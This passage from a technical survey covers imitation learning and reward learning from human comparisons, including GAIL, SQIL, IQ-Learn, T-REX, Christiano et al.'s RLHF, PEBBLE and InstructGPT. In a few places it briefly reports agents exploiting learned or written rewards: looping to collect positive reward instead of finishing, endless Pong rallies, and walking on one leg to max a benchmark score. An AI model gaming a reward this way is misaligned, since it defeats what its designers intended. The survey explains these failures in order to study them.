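In tests on a simulated walker and the Atari game Beamrider, cloning did not get noticeably worse as tasks got longer. But the experts were neural networks with the same architecture as the learners, so the first condition held by design. It probably failed in the kart game, where a linear function of a 25-by-19-pixel image had to imitate a human driver. In the Mario test, the expert could read the game's internal state, which the learner couldn't see. The two sets of results are therefore compatible. People who demonstrate tasks for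 robots are more like the kart driver than a network of known design.

### A classifier as the reward

Another way to keep a learner near the expert's states is to let it practise and reward it for behaving like the expert. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, introduced GAIL, which gets this reward from a classifier, D. The classifier estimates the probability that a given step came from the learner and not the expert. Training repeats three steps:

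1. Run the current policy and record its states and actions.
2. Update the classifier so that it separates these from the expert's more accurately.
3. Make a small change to the policy that increases its return, with −log D(s, a) as the reward.

The full objective is

min over π, max over D, of E_π[log D(s, a)] + E_expert[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π)

where H(π) is the policy's entropy and λ sets how much randomness to encourage. Feature matching compares the totals of a few chosen features, but GAIL compares how often the learner and the expert take each action in each state.

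In the corridor, suppose the learner starts by flipping a coin at every step. If the classifier trains on equal numbers of runs from the learner and the expert, without discounting, its best estimates are these:

| Step | Times per run, learner | Times per run, expert | D | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward in cell 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| Forward in cell 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Forward in cell 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
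| Back in cells 1, 2 and 3 | 3, 2 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The rewards favour going forward, but they are never negative, so they can also create a loop with positive total reward. At γ = 0.9, stepping back from cell 3 and then walking to the goal earns 0.93, compared with 0.69 for entering the goal at once. GAIL updates the classifier after each small policy change, so the rewards for hovering near the goal would soon fall.

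Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, using trained policies as experts. Each demonstration contained about 50 steps. The table gives average scores on four of the harder tasks with the smallest set of demonstrations they tried.

| Task | Demonstrations | Cloning | Feature matching | GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4 | −494 | 734 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| Hopper | 4 | 51 | 3,572 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
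| Ant | 4 | 1,612 | −2,053 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 10,201 | 9,575 |

GAIL needs few demonstrations but a lot of interaction with the environment. Training the simulated humanoid took 75 million steps, roughly as many as an agent needs to learn from the true reward. Behavioral cloning did better than GAIL on Reacher, a simple arm-reaching task, when there were only four demonstrations.

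### Getting a reward out of the classifier

Once the learner behaves exactly like the expert, the classifier can't distinguish the two, so D is 0.5 for every step. In the corridor, every step would then earn 0.69, whether or not it led toward the goal. GAIL's reward is therefore useful only during training.

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restructured the classifier to fix this. In their method, AIRL, D is the probability that a step came from the expert, and it has a fixed form:

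D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s)), with f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The formula for D includes the learner's action probability, π(a | s), so when D reaches 0.5, f must equal log π(a | s), which is the expert's advantage. Training on an advantage alone only teaches an agent to copy the expert, so AIRL splits it into a reward, g, and a shaping term. The function h in that term absorbs the potential-based shaping that leaves behaviour unchanged.

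If the true reward depends only on the state and actions have predictable results, g recovers the reward up to a constant. Cao and colleagues needed a second environment or discount factor to do this for general rewards. AIRL instead assumes that actions don't affect the reward. The constant is harmless in a task that never ends, but in the corridor a large positive constant would give the agent a reason not to finish.

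Fu and colleagues used AIRL to learn a reward from a four-legged "ant", then disabled and shrank two of its legs and trained a new policy on that reward. The new policy learned to turn round and crawl, scoring 130.3. A policy copied with GAIL scored −58.8 and didn't move forward, while training on the true reward gave 315.5. On unchanged tasks, AIRL and GAIL did about equally well, provided AIRL's reward could depend on actions. With a state-only reward, AIRL's score on HalfCheetah was about half the expert's, so using a reward that transfers can reduce performance on the original task. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) still lists AIRL's tolerance of imperfect demonstrations as an advantage and the amount of computation it needs as a drawback.

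### SQIL: a reward of 1 or 0

Training a policy and a classifier against each other is often unstable. *SQIL* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019) removes the classifier and uses fixed rewards. Every demonstrated step gets a reward of 1, and every step the agent takes gets 0, even if the expert would have done the same. The agent stores both kinds of experience and trains on equal amounts of each.

The algorithm is soft Q-learning, which replaces the maximum in the Bellman equation with a smooth version:

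V(s) = log Σ over a of exp(Q(s, a))

Soft Q imitation learning (SQIL) moves Q(s, a) towards 1 + γV(s′) for a demonstrated step and towards γV(s′) for a step the agent took itself. The policy takes each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)). A state that the expert never visited gets a high value if it leads back to one the expert did visit, so the agent learns to recover from mistakes.

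Reddy and colleagues tested this in a car-racing game by starting the car at right angles to the track, a position missing from the demonstrations.

| Method | Score from the usual start | Score from the turned start |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 698 | −45 |
| GAIL, with Q-learning | −66 | −97 |
| SQIL | 704 | 375 |
| Expert | 704 | 480 |

The cloned policy mostly drove straight into the grass. GAIL failed even from the usual start, apparently because its classifier couldn't learn from images. In a lunar-landing game with a new starting position, SQIL landed successfully 89% of the time, GAIL 67% and cloning 7%. SQIL's success rate fell to 41% at γ = 0 and to 12% without practising in the environment, so it depends on learning where actions lead.

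As the learner improves, it collects more expert-like steps that earn 0. Equal sampling keeps the average reward for such a step from falling below one half, but Reddy and colleagues still advise stopping once the training error levels off. They had no proof that SQIL eventually matches the expert. It might not in the corridor, because rewarding demonstrated forward steps with 1 and steps back with 0 recreates the generous trainer's positive circuit. Letting the rewards continue after the goal again fixes this. The problem may be rare in practice, since SQIL did well in the lunar game, which also ends when the goal is reached, on landing.

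### IQ-Learn: one function for the policy and the reward

SQIL fixes the reward and learns a Q-function. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, learn a Q-function and work out the reward from it. The soft Bellman equation normally calculates Q-values from a reward:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)]

Moving one term to the other side gives the inverse step:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ · E[V(s′)]

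Since V depends only on Q, any Q-function determines both a reward and a policy, π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). Suppose that in every cell of the corridor, forward has a Q-value of 2 and back has 0. The agent then goes forward 88% of the time, and V is 2.13 in each cell and 0 at the goal. At γ = 0.9, the implied reward is 2 for entering the goal, 0.09 for any other forward step and −1.91 for a step back.

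GAIL has to search for a policy and a classifier at the same time because each depends on the other. Here the best policy for any Q-function is already known, so only one search remains, for the Q-function that maximises

E_expert[φ(Q(s, a) − γV(s′))] − (1 − γ) · E[V(s₀)]

The first term raises the implied reward of the expert's steps, and the second lowers the value of the starting states, so that other behaviour doesn't look equally good. The function φ keeps the rewards from growing without limit. One choice is φ(x) = x − x²/(4α), where a smaller α penalises large rewards more strongly. The agent can train on the demonstrations alone or also practise in the environment.

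With a single demonstration and practice in the simulator, IQ-Learn scored 5,227 on the humanoid task, compared with 5,313 for the expert and 233 for GAIL. It also came close to the expert on four other control tasks. In three Atari games, it scored three to seven times as high as SQIL on a scale where random play is 0 and the expert is 1.

On Hopper, the implied rewards had a correlation of 0.99 with the true ones. But the inverse step uses the next state, so the reward depends on how the environment works. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the reward can't simply be moved to a different environment, which AIRL was designed to allow.

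### Cloning in robots and language models

Cloning remains the usual way to train robot policies on large sets of demonstrations. Large sets help most when the demonstrations are varied, as the near-identical kart laps showed. They also come from many people, who may pass an obstacle on different sides, so the policy has to represent several good actions, because averaging them could steer the robot into the obstacle. Pure copying still does poorly with small sets, as it did on the delivery robot, so many robot systems add corrections or ratings.

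Language modelling is also a form of cloning, as Foster and colleagues point out. In supervised fine-tuning, a model trains on example answers, often written by people, and learns to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. The text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the loss is the log loss at the start of this section.

Foster and colleagues' conditions hold only partly for language models. A language model uses the same parameters at every position. But writers phrase the same answer in many ways, so the slower rate for varying experts applies. Writers may also know things that the model can't work out from the prompt. When Foster and colleagues trained small models to close sequences of brackets, errors increased with length. They attribute this to longer sequences needing a more complex policy, rather than to compounding errors.

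Errors can also compound in text, because a model trains on sentences people wrote but has to continue its own. Ross and colleagues measured a mild version of this problem in handwriting recognition, where a program used its guess for one letter to help read the next. The program reached 83.6% accuracy when it always had the correct previous letter during training, and 85.5% when trained with DAgger.

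Inverse reinforcement learning suits language models unusually well because the result of adding a token to a text is completely predictable. A language model already scores each possible token and turns the scores into probabilities the same way a soft Q-function does. One can therefore treat the scores as Q-values and use IQ-Learn's inverse step to calculate a reward for every token. But cloning alone doesn't make this reward meaningful. Adding 5 to every score at one position leaves the probabilities unchanged but changes the rewards there and one token earlier. This is the same ambiguity Cao and colleagues described. An objective like IQ-Learn's reduces it by also constraining how the scores at successive positions relate to each other.

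### Ranked demonstrations and better-than-expert behaviour

All of these methods aim to match the demonstrator, which is a poor goal if the demonstrator isn't very good. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) introduced T-REX, which uses demonstrations ranked from worst to best. It learns a reward function that gives higher-ranked demonstrations higher total reward, usually with the Bradley–Terry model, and then trains an agent on that function. It doesn't require a record of the demonstrator's actions.

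Suppose a person in the corridor makes three runs, stepping back six, four and two times in cell 1 before walking to the goal. The runs take nine, seven and five steps, and the person ranks shorter runs higher. A clone of all three would average seven steps. If T-REX learns a reward of −1 per step, it gives the seven-step run an 88% chance of beating the nine-step run, which agrees with the ranking. An agent that maximises this reward takes three steps, fewer than in any demonstration.

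But the three runs differ only in the time spent in cell 1, so a reward of −1 for each step in that cell and 0 elsewhere explains the ranking equally well. An agent trained on it would leave cell 1 immediately and then have no reason to go to the goal. Extrapolation works only if the difference between better and worse demonstrations still tracks the goal when the agent goes beyond the best demonstration. This is more likely when the demonstrations are more varied, such as when they include some where the person also hesitates in cells 2 and 3.

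The experiments covered three simulated locomotion tasks, with demonstrations of different quality. On two of the tasks, HalfCheetah and Hopper, T-REX clearly outperformed the demonstrations at every quality level tested.

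## Reward models trained on comparisons of behaviour

T-REX learns a reward from a ranking that someone makes once, before training begins. A person can also compare short clips of the agent's own behaviour, and continue to do so as the agent improves. A neural network, the reward model, learns from these choices to predict a reward for any step. The agent can then practise for millions of steps while the person looks at a few hundred or a few thousand clips.

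### The training loop

Early work on comparisons mostly dealt with small tasks or hand-designed features. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled the idea up to deep neural networks. Their method runs three processes side by side:

1. The agent acts, and a standard deep reinforcement-learning algorithm changes its policy to collect more of the reward that the reward model predicts.
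2. The system picks pairs of short segments from this behaviour and shows them to a person as video clips. The person chooses the better clip, calls it a tie, or says that they can't tell.
3. Supervised learning fits the reward model to the answers so far, and the agent continues training on the updated rewards.

The system discards "can't tell" answers and counts a tie as half a vote for each clip. The agent learns only from the reward model's predictions, not directly from the person's answers, so it can use almost any reinforcement-learning algorithm.

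### The Bradley–Terry model

A choice between two clips isn't a number, so the method needs a rule that connects choices to rewards. Christiano and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Let R₁ and R₂ be the sums of the predicted rewards over the two segments. The probability that the person prefers the first is

P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(R₂ − R₁))

If the segments are worth 3 and 2, P is 0.73. If their values differ by 3, P is 0.95, and if they are equal, P is 0.5. Chess ratings work the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

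The reward model trains by minimising the negative log of the probability it gave to the person's choice. If the person picks the segment worth 3, the loss is 0.31, and the update raises that segment's total and lowers the other's with a strength of 0.27, the probability the model gave to the other choice. If the person picks the segment worth 2, the loss is 1.31 and the strength is 0.73. The update applies equally to every step in a segment because the choice doesn't show which steps were good, so the model has to learn that from many comparisons.

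Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, this is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two segments' features. They also note that comparisons reveal only differences in reward. Segments worth 103 and 102 also give a probability of 0.73.

That can cause problems in tasks that end. In the corridor, a reward of −1 per step makes the agent hurry and a reward of +1 makes it stay forever, but both predict an even split between any two segments of equal length. Christiano and colleagues avoided this by removing early endings. When a simulated robot fell over, the run continued, and the agent had to learn that falling was bad. They also removed early endings because an ending gives away information about the task.

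People also sometimes press the wrong key, even when the answer is obvious. The researchers therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random, which changes the predicted probability from P to 0.9P + 0.05. If two segments differ by 5 in predicted reward and the person picks the worse one, this adjustment cuts the resulting update to about a ninth of its size.

### Robots, Atari games and a backflip

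Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. Each has a built-in reward, which the researchers hid from the agent and used for scoring. Contractors read a short description of each task and then compared clips of one to two seconds, taking three to five seconds per pair. For comparison, a program gave "synthetic" answers by always preferring the clip with more built-in reward.

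With 700 comparisons, the robot agents nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, they did slightly better than those agents, perhaps because the learned reward also credits behaviour that usually comes just before a reward. Human answers were typically a little less useful than synthetic ones. The exception was a four-legged "ant", for which contractors had instructions to prefer a robot that was standing upright, and this hint helped.

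Atari was harder, even with 5,500 human comparisons per game.

| Game | Result compared with training on the true score |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | Equal or close with 3,300 synthetic comparisons |
| Seaquest, Qbert | Close in the end with synthetic comparisons, but slower |
| Space Invaders, Breakout | Large improvement, but never equal |
| Enduro | Better with human comparisons |

In the racing game Enduro, an agent that explores at random rarely passes another car, so it rarely earns any reward. The contractors favoured any progress towards passing one, which gave the agent something to learn from. In Qbert, the agent trained with human feedback never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. Each result with human feedback comes from a single run, and one of the researchers supplied the answers for two of the robot tasks.

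The method is most useful for behaviour that no one has written a reward function for. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons. An agent playing Enduro learned to drive level with other cars instead of passing them from about 1,300 comparisons. The researchers made these comparisons themselves, so the examples show what people who understand the system can teach it.

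Human labour no longer cost far more than computing. For an Atari game, 5,000 answers took people about five hours, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, and the computing cost about $25.

### Why the comparisons have to continue

Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start. The reward model then captured only part of the true reward, and agents that maximised it behaved strangely. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves.

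The reward model had been trained only on clips of an agent that could barely play, so it had to extrapolate to anything a better player might do. As with DAgger, people need to give feedback on the new situations the agent reaches as it learns. The 2017 experiments therefore collected some comparisons from an untrained agent (a quarter of the total in the robot tasks) and the rest during training, at a gradually falling rate.

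Other variations showed why the method uses comparisons of clips. On the robot tasks, comparing clips worked much better than making the same number of comparisons between single frames. Longer clips were more informative than short ones, but less informative per frame. The researchers chose the shortest clips that people could judge without spending most of their time working out what was happening. Learning from comparisons also worked much better on the robot tasks than learning from the exact total reward of each clip, probably because these totals varied so much in size. In the Atari games, neither was consistently better.

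### PEBBLE: reusing old experience

The reward model changes during training, so the 2017 agents used on-policy algorithms, which discard experience soon after collecting it. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) instead used soft actor-critic, an off-policy algorithm that reuses stored experience.

Each stored step includes the reward that the model predicted at the time. Suppose the corridor agent stepped back from cell 2 and the untrained reward model gave that step +0.3. After training on a few comparisons, the model predicts −0.5, but the memory still contains +0.3, so the agent would keep learning from the old value. PEBBLE recalculates the reward of every stored step whenever the reward model changes, which takes some computation but no human time.

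PEBBLE also has the agent explore without human feedback before the first comparisons. An untrained agent mostly twitches, and clips of twitching are hard to compare and give the reward model little to learn from. During exploration, the agent earns a reward for reaching states far from those it has already visited, measured by the distance to a near neighbour among its stored states. The first clips the person sees therefore show a variety of behaviour.

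Lee and colleagues compared PEBBLE with the 2017 method, updated to use PPO, a newer on-policy algorithm. A program made the comparisons used for training. With 1,400 comparisons, PEBBLE matched soft actor-critic trained on the true reward on three walking and running tasks. The 2017 method didn't match PPO trained on the true reward, even with more comparisons. PEBBLE also matched soft actor-critic trained on the true reward on six robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark. On the four-legged walking task, recalculating the stored rewards greatly improved performance, and exploring first improved it further.

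When the researchers made the comparisons themselves, 50 were enough to teach a backflip and 200 to teach a four-legged robot to wave a leg. A 2017 method used 900 comparisons for the backflip, although nobody ran the two methods side by side on that task. In another test, a two-legged walker trained on the benchmark's written reward got the maximum score by walking on one leg, whereas an agent trained with 200 human comparisons walked on both.

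### Teachers who make mistakes

A program that always picks the segment with more reward is an unrealistically good teacher. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark with teachers that each have one weakness:

| Simulated teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Stochastic | Chooses at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities |
| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
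| Skip | Refuses to answer if neither segment is good enough |
| Equal | Calls a tie if the totals are close |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of the clip |

PEBBLE beat the updated 2017 method in most of the tests. Both methods did fairly well with the perfect teacher and with the teachers that skipped questions or declared ties. On the four-legged walking task, skips and ties even helped, presumably because a forced choice between two nearly equal clips exaggerates a tiny difference. Wrong answers were much more harmful, and both methods often did poorly with the stochastic and mistake-prone teachers.

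The benchmark is a good test of robustness to random errors, but it can't test the assumption that people compare total reward, because all of its teachers do. It also uses only one teacher at a time, whereas the 2026 paper *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* runs PEBBLE with four simulated experts who differ in reliability.

### Which pairs to show

Most pairs of clips improve the reward model very little, so the choice of pairs matters when human time is short. The best pair would be the one whose answer is expected to improve the agent most, but finding that pair would require predicting how the agent would behave after each possible answer, which is impractical.

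Christiano and colleagues instead trained three reward models on different samples of the data. They drew ten times as many pairs as they needed and kept those on which the models disagreed most. PEBBLE usually picks pairs with high entropy, meaning that the predicted probability is close to 0.5. These two rules can select different pairs. If three models give a pair probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the answer will show that at least one of them is wrong. If all three give 0.5, the entropy is just as high, but the clips may be equally good.

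The evidence for these rules is mixed. In the 2017 experiments, choosing pairs by disagreement gave worse results on some tasks than choosing at random. In the PEBBLE experiments, choosing by either disagreement or entropy helped on the four-legged walking task but made no difference on two easier ones. In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues found the same benefit on the four-legged task, even though uncertain pairs produced more ties. Choosing pairs to cover the widest range of behaviours was slower and no better than choosing at random.

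*OPRIDE* (2026) proposes a way to choose pairs for comparison when the agent can't practise and has to learn from a fixed set of recordings. Its method scored 59.4 on a Meta-World task that involves pushing a coffee cup, where the next best method scored 42.0, but it scored 61.4 on a basketball task, where another method scored 82.7. An agent that has a model of its environment can also request comparisons of behaviour it has simulated but not carried out.

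### Do people add up rewards?

The Bradley–Terry model can use any score for a segment. Scoring a segment by the sum of its rewards is a separate assumption, and it leads to odd predictions. In the corridor, with a reward of −1 per step, a step forward from cell 1 and a step back from cell 2 both total −1. The model therefore predicts that people will choose each equally often, although nearly anyone who knows where the goal is would prefer the step forward.

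Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, suggest that people judge by regret, which measures how far a segment falls short of the best possible behaviour. The regret of a step is V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a), the negative of the best policy's advantage, and the regret of a segment is the sum over its steps. Going forward from cell 1 has a regret of 0, and going back from cell 2 has a regret of −2 − (−4) = 2. With these values, the same formula gives the step forward a probability of 0.88 of being preferred.

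| First step | Second step | Chance of preferring the first, summed reward | Chance of preferring the first, regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward from cell 1 | Back from cell 2 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Back from cell 1 | Back from cell 3 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Forward from cell 1 | Forward from cell 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If people compared summed rewards, their answers about single steps in the corridor would be random and contain no information about the goal. If they compared regret instead, their answers would show which way to go. The last row suggests that regret doesn't fully explain people's answers either, since many people would probably prefer the step that reaches the goal.

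Knox and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons of every possible pair, judgements based on regret always determine which policies are best, while judgements based on summed reward sometimes don't. One reason is the added constant in tasks that can end. Another is chance. Suppose a gamble has even odds of winning 11 or losing 10. It is worth taking, but it wouldn't be if the prize were 9. Someone who always prefers the higher total ranks winning above not playing, and not playing above losing, whatever the prize is, so their answers can't show whether the gamble is worth taking. Someone who judges by regret compares the decisions themselves, so their answers would change with the prize.

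To find out how people compare behaviour, the researchers recruited participants online to play a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination was worth $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50. Each move cost a dollar or two, and coins and roadblocks changed the amount slightly. Participants learned these rules, played the game and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short segments. After the researchers removed people who had misunderstood the task, 1,812 answers from 50 people remained.

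| Prediction | Average loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.69 |
| Summed reward | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

The regret model predicted the answers better than the summed-reward model, but neither predicted them very well. A loss of 0.57 is about what a model would get by giving each person's actual choice a probability of 57%. Ties account for some of the loss, because no prediction can get a loss below 0.69 on a tie. The values of the states where a segment began and ended also affected people's choices even when the difference in summed reward stayed the same, which the summed-reward model can't explain.

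The researchers then learned rewards from these answers. With about 180 answers or more, both models led to nearly optimal policies. With sets of about 18 to 90 answers, the regret model did so more often. The researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons purely to improve the summed-reward model's results, and without that batch its policies were worse than moving at random.

Regret is harder to use because calculating it requires the optimal values for a reward that is still changing. Knox and colleagues estimated these values from a set of policies prepared in advance, which is feasible on a small grid. The regret model also assumes that people recognise the best behaviour. When raters don't understand the task, this assumption may be no more realistic than assuming that they add up rewards.

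How people judge may depend partly on their instructions. The contractors in 2017 were told to "only decide on events you actually witness in the clip", which pushed them towards judging by summed reward. But their preference for cars that were about to overtake in Enduro looks more like a judgement about what would happen next. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) considers how to get people to judge in the way the algorithm assumes. It also notes that summed reward remains attractive because it makes learning a reward simpler.

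### Using an advantage as a reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation of why methods based on summed reward work even if people judge by regret. The summed-reward and regret models both put a sum over the segment's steps into the same formula. An algorithm that fits this sum to judgements based on regret therefore learns the optimal advantage, and the agent then trains on that advantage as if it were a reward.

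With an exact advantage, this is harmless. In the corridor, going forward has an advantage of 0 everywhere, and going back has an advantage of −1 in cell 1 and −2 in cells 2 and 3. An agent can collect at most 0, and only by going forward every time. The discount factor doesn't matter, because the best possible future is always worth 0. Learning is also faster, since each step's reward already shows whether the action was right. In the researchers' grid worlds, Q-learning needed less practice with a learned advantage than with the true reward.

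The problem is the constant that comparisons can't determine. Suppose the learned function is too high by 1.5 everywhere. Going forward then earns 1.5, and going back in cell 1 earns 0.5. Staying in cell 1 becomes another positive circuit. Without discounting, the agent can collect 0.5 per step there forever, so it never finishes. If the learned function is too low instead, an agent can end a task that it should have continued.

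Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 tests in 90 small grid worlds to compare this approach with choosing the action that has the highest learned advantage. The two performed differently in 75 tests. In 73 of those, the better performer was the one you would expect from whether the agent could find a loop with a positive total. Choosing the highest advantage avoids the problem because adding a constant to every action's advantage doesn't change which is highest. It also needs no further reinforcement learning. TAMER agents choose actions this way, and contrastive preference learning uses the same view of comparisons to train a policy directly.

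The researchers suggest that designers who don't want to commit to either model of human judgement include segments that continue after the end of a run, with a reward of 0 for every extra step. In the corridor, one such segment could enter the goal from cell 3 and then stay there. With a reward of −1 per step, its total is −1, while a two-step segment inside the corridor totals −2. With +1 per step, the segment inside the corridor has the higher total, so comparing the two can now distinguish these rewards. In the experiments, including such segments brought the highest learned advantage in each state closer to 0 but didn't completely remove the bias.

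### Reducing comparisons to ordinary reinforcement learning

A comparison contains less information than a reward, so learning from comparisons might seem to be a fundamentally harder problem. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, prove that under certain conditions it isn't. They place an interface between an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm and the person. The interface keeps a list of all the reward functions that still fit the answers, together with one fixed reference run. When the algorithm asks for the reward of a new run, the interface does one of two things:

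- If all the remaining reward functions roughly agree on how much better the new run is than the reference run, it returns that difference without asking anyone.
- If they disagree, it asks for many comparisons of the two runs and converts the share of votes into a difference in reward. It then removes the reward functions that don't fit.

If the new run wins 73 of 100 comparisons, for example, inverting the Bradley–Terry formula gives a reward difference of about 1. The algorithm needs no more practice in the environment than it would with a true reward. The number of comparisons it needs depends on how complicated the reward is and how accurate it has to be, not directly on how long the agent practises. This fits the results of Christiano and colleagues, whose agents practised for millions of steps with a few thousand comparisons.

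The proof assumes that the true reward is among the functions the interface considers, and that the reinforcement-learning algorithm can tolerate small errors in the reward, as most can. It also assumes that the formula for turning a difference in reward into a probability is known, and that the probability keeps rising noticeably as the difference grows. Wang and colleagues show that without this last condition it can be impossible to identify the best policy. Some inconsistency in people's answers is useful, because if people always chose the better run, their answers would show which run was better but never by how much. The gamble with a prize of 9 or 11 has the same problem.

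The Bradley–Terry curve meets the condition, but barely does when differences are large, because its slope falls from about 0.045 at a difference of 3 to 0.000045 at a difference of 10. The number of comparisons needed for the guarantee grows with the inverse square of the smallest slope, so raising the largest difference from 3 to 10 multiplies it by about a million. The proof also treats repeated answers to the same question as independent. A person who sees the same two runs 100 times will probably give the same answer every time, so in practice the answers would have to come from different people. The result is better read as showing what is possible than as estimating how many comparisons a project needs.

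Wang and colleagues also consider preferences that no reward can explain, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. No single run is best in that case, so they look for a policy, possibly a random mixture, that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy. In this example, it would choose A, B and C each a third of the time. Finding such a policy amounts to solving a game in which two copies of the agent each try to produce the preferred run.

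### Comparisons with reasons, and comparisons from other models

A comparison shows which clip is better but not why, so a reward model can learn to favour something irrelevant that the better clips happen to share. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) adds a stated reason to each comparison. After training on 2,000 of these comparisons for each of three Meta-World tasks, its reward models transferred to a new task better than two baseline methods did, without further comparisons. The simulator's own reward determined which clip was preferred, so these results don't show how well the method works with reasons that people give.

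Much recent work on robot control tries to replace most of the human comparisons. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, can compare two clips if someone describes the task in words. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) used Google's Gemini to make the comparisons for Meta-World tasks and a real robot arm. It trained the policy directly on these comparisons and used dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, to limit the effect of wrong ones.

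Random errors did a lot of damage in *B-Pref*, so it makes sense to use a small model as a judge only where it is reliable. In *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL*, Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2026) let a small vision-language model label the pairs where its confidence is high and send the rest to a more reliable judge that takes more resources to use. They also use the second judge's answers to fine-tune the small model. On several robot-arm tasks, this method matched or beat earlier ones with up to 80% fewer answers from the second judge. Reusing the fine-tuned model on further tasks brought the total reduction to 90%.

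*SPEAR* (2026) applies a similar idea to the choice of pairs. It predicts whether the vision-language model can tell two clips apart, and queries the model only about pairs that are both answerable and informative. Early in training, when few pairs meet both conditions, the agent learns from a temporary reward function that the vision-language model wrote.

A model that judges from images, like the human raters, can't see how hard a care robot is pressing on a patient's arm. Because some parts of a task are easier to put into a formula, *CoRe* (2026) combines a formal reward with a reward model trained on a vision-language model's comparisons. It also uses the vision-language model's preferences to design and revise the formal reward. The combination outperformed existing methods in simulation and on real robot-arm tasks.

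## Reinforcement learning of language models against a reward model

Researchers train language models with the same method they used to teach a simulated robot to do backflips, but with written answers instead of video clips. The environment is much simpler than a robot's.

### An environment that only appends text

As in supervised fine-tuning, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. The environment only appends that token to the text. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) point out in *RLHF Deciphered* that the number of possible actions is very large. The LLaMA models choose from 32,000 tokens at every step, compared with two actions in the corridor.

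The reward model usually scores only finished answers, so most of these steps receive no reward. Many methods therefore simplify the task further and treat the prompt as the state and the whole answer as a single action. The episode ends after one answer, and the next prompt does not depend on it. This setup is called a contextual bandit, named after "one-armed bandit" slot machines. In the corridor, it would mean choosing a complete route in advance and getting one score for it.

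In a bandit problem, the model collects exactly one reward per prompt whatever it writes, so there can be no positive circuit. Adding a constant to every reward therefore makes no difference, although it could trap the corridor agent. But the bandit simplification ignores how an answer affects the user's next message, and it doesn't suit a model that runs programs and reacts to the results.

### The three stages of InstructGPT

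Most later work followed the approach of Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They started with OpenAI's GPT-3, which could continue a text but often ignored instructions, and hired about 40 contractors.

1. Using about 13,000 prompts with example answers, they trained GPT-3 to imitate the answers (supervised fine-tuning).
2. For 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers. A reward model with 6 billion parameters learned from these rankings, using the Bradley–Terry formula.
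3. The fine-tuned model answered 31,000 further prompts, without human labels, and PPO adjusted it to earn more reward.

Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons and takes much less work than making each one separately. But these comparisons overlap heavily. When the researchers shuffled the comparisons from all prompts into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, so they processed all the comparisons for each prompt together. Contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. In a test with five groups of contractors, reward models predicted the choices of contractors they had learned from with 72% accuracy, and those of other contractors with 70%.

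Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to behave. They also preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences. Training made the model worse at some standard language tests, but Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing in updates on ordinary text.

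Those models are now several generations old, but the reason for adding the later stages to imitation still holds. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) attributes the benefit of these stages partly to exploration, since a model trained against a reward can find better answers than the ones people wrote for it.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

A reward model is reliable only for answers like those it learned from. Ouyang and colleagues therefore charged the model for moving away from the reference policy, π_ref, which was the fine-tuned model from the first stage. For a prompt x and an answer y, the objective is to maximise

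E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), where KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))]

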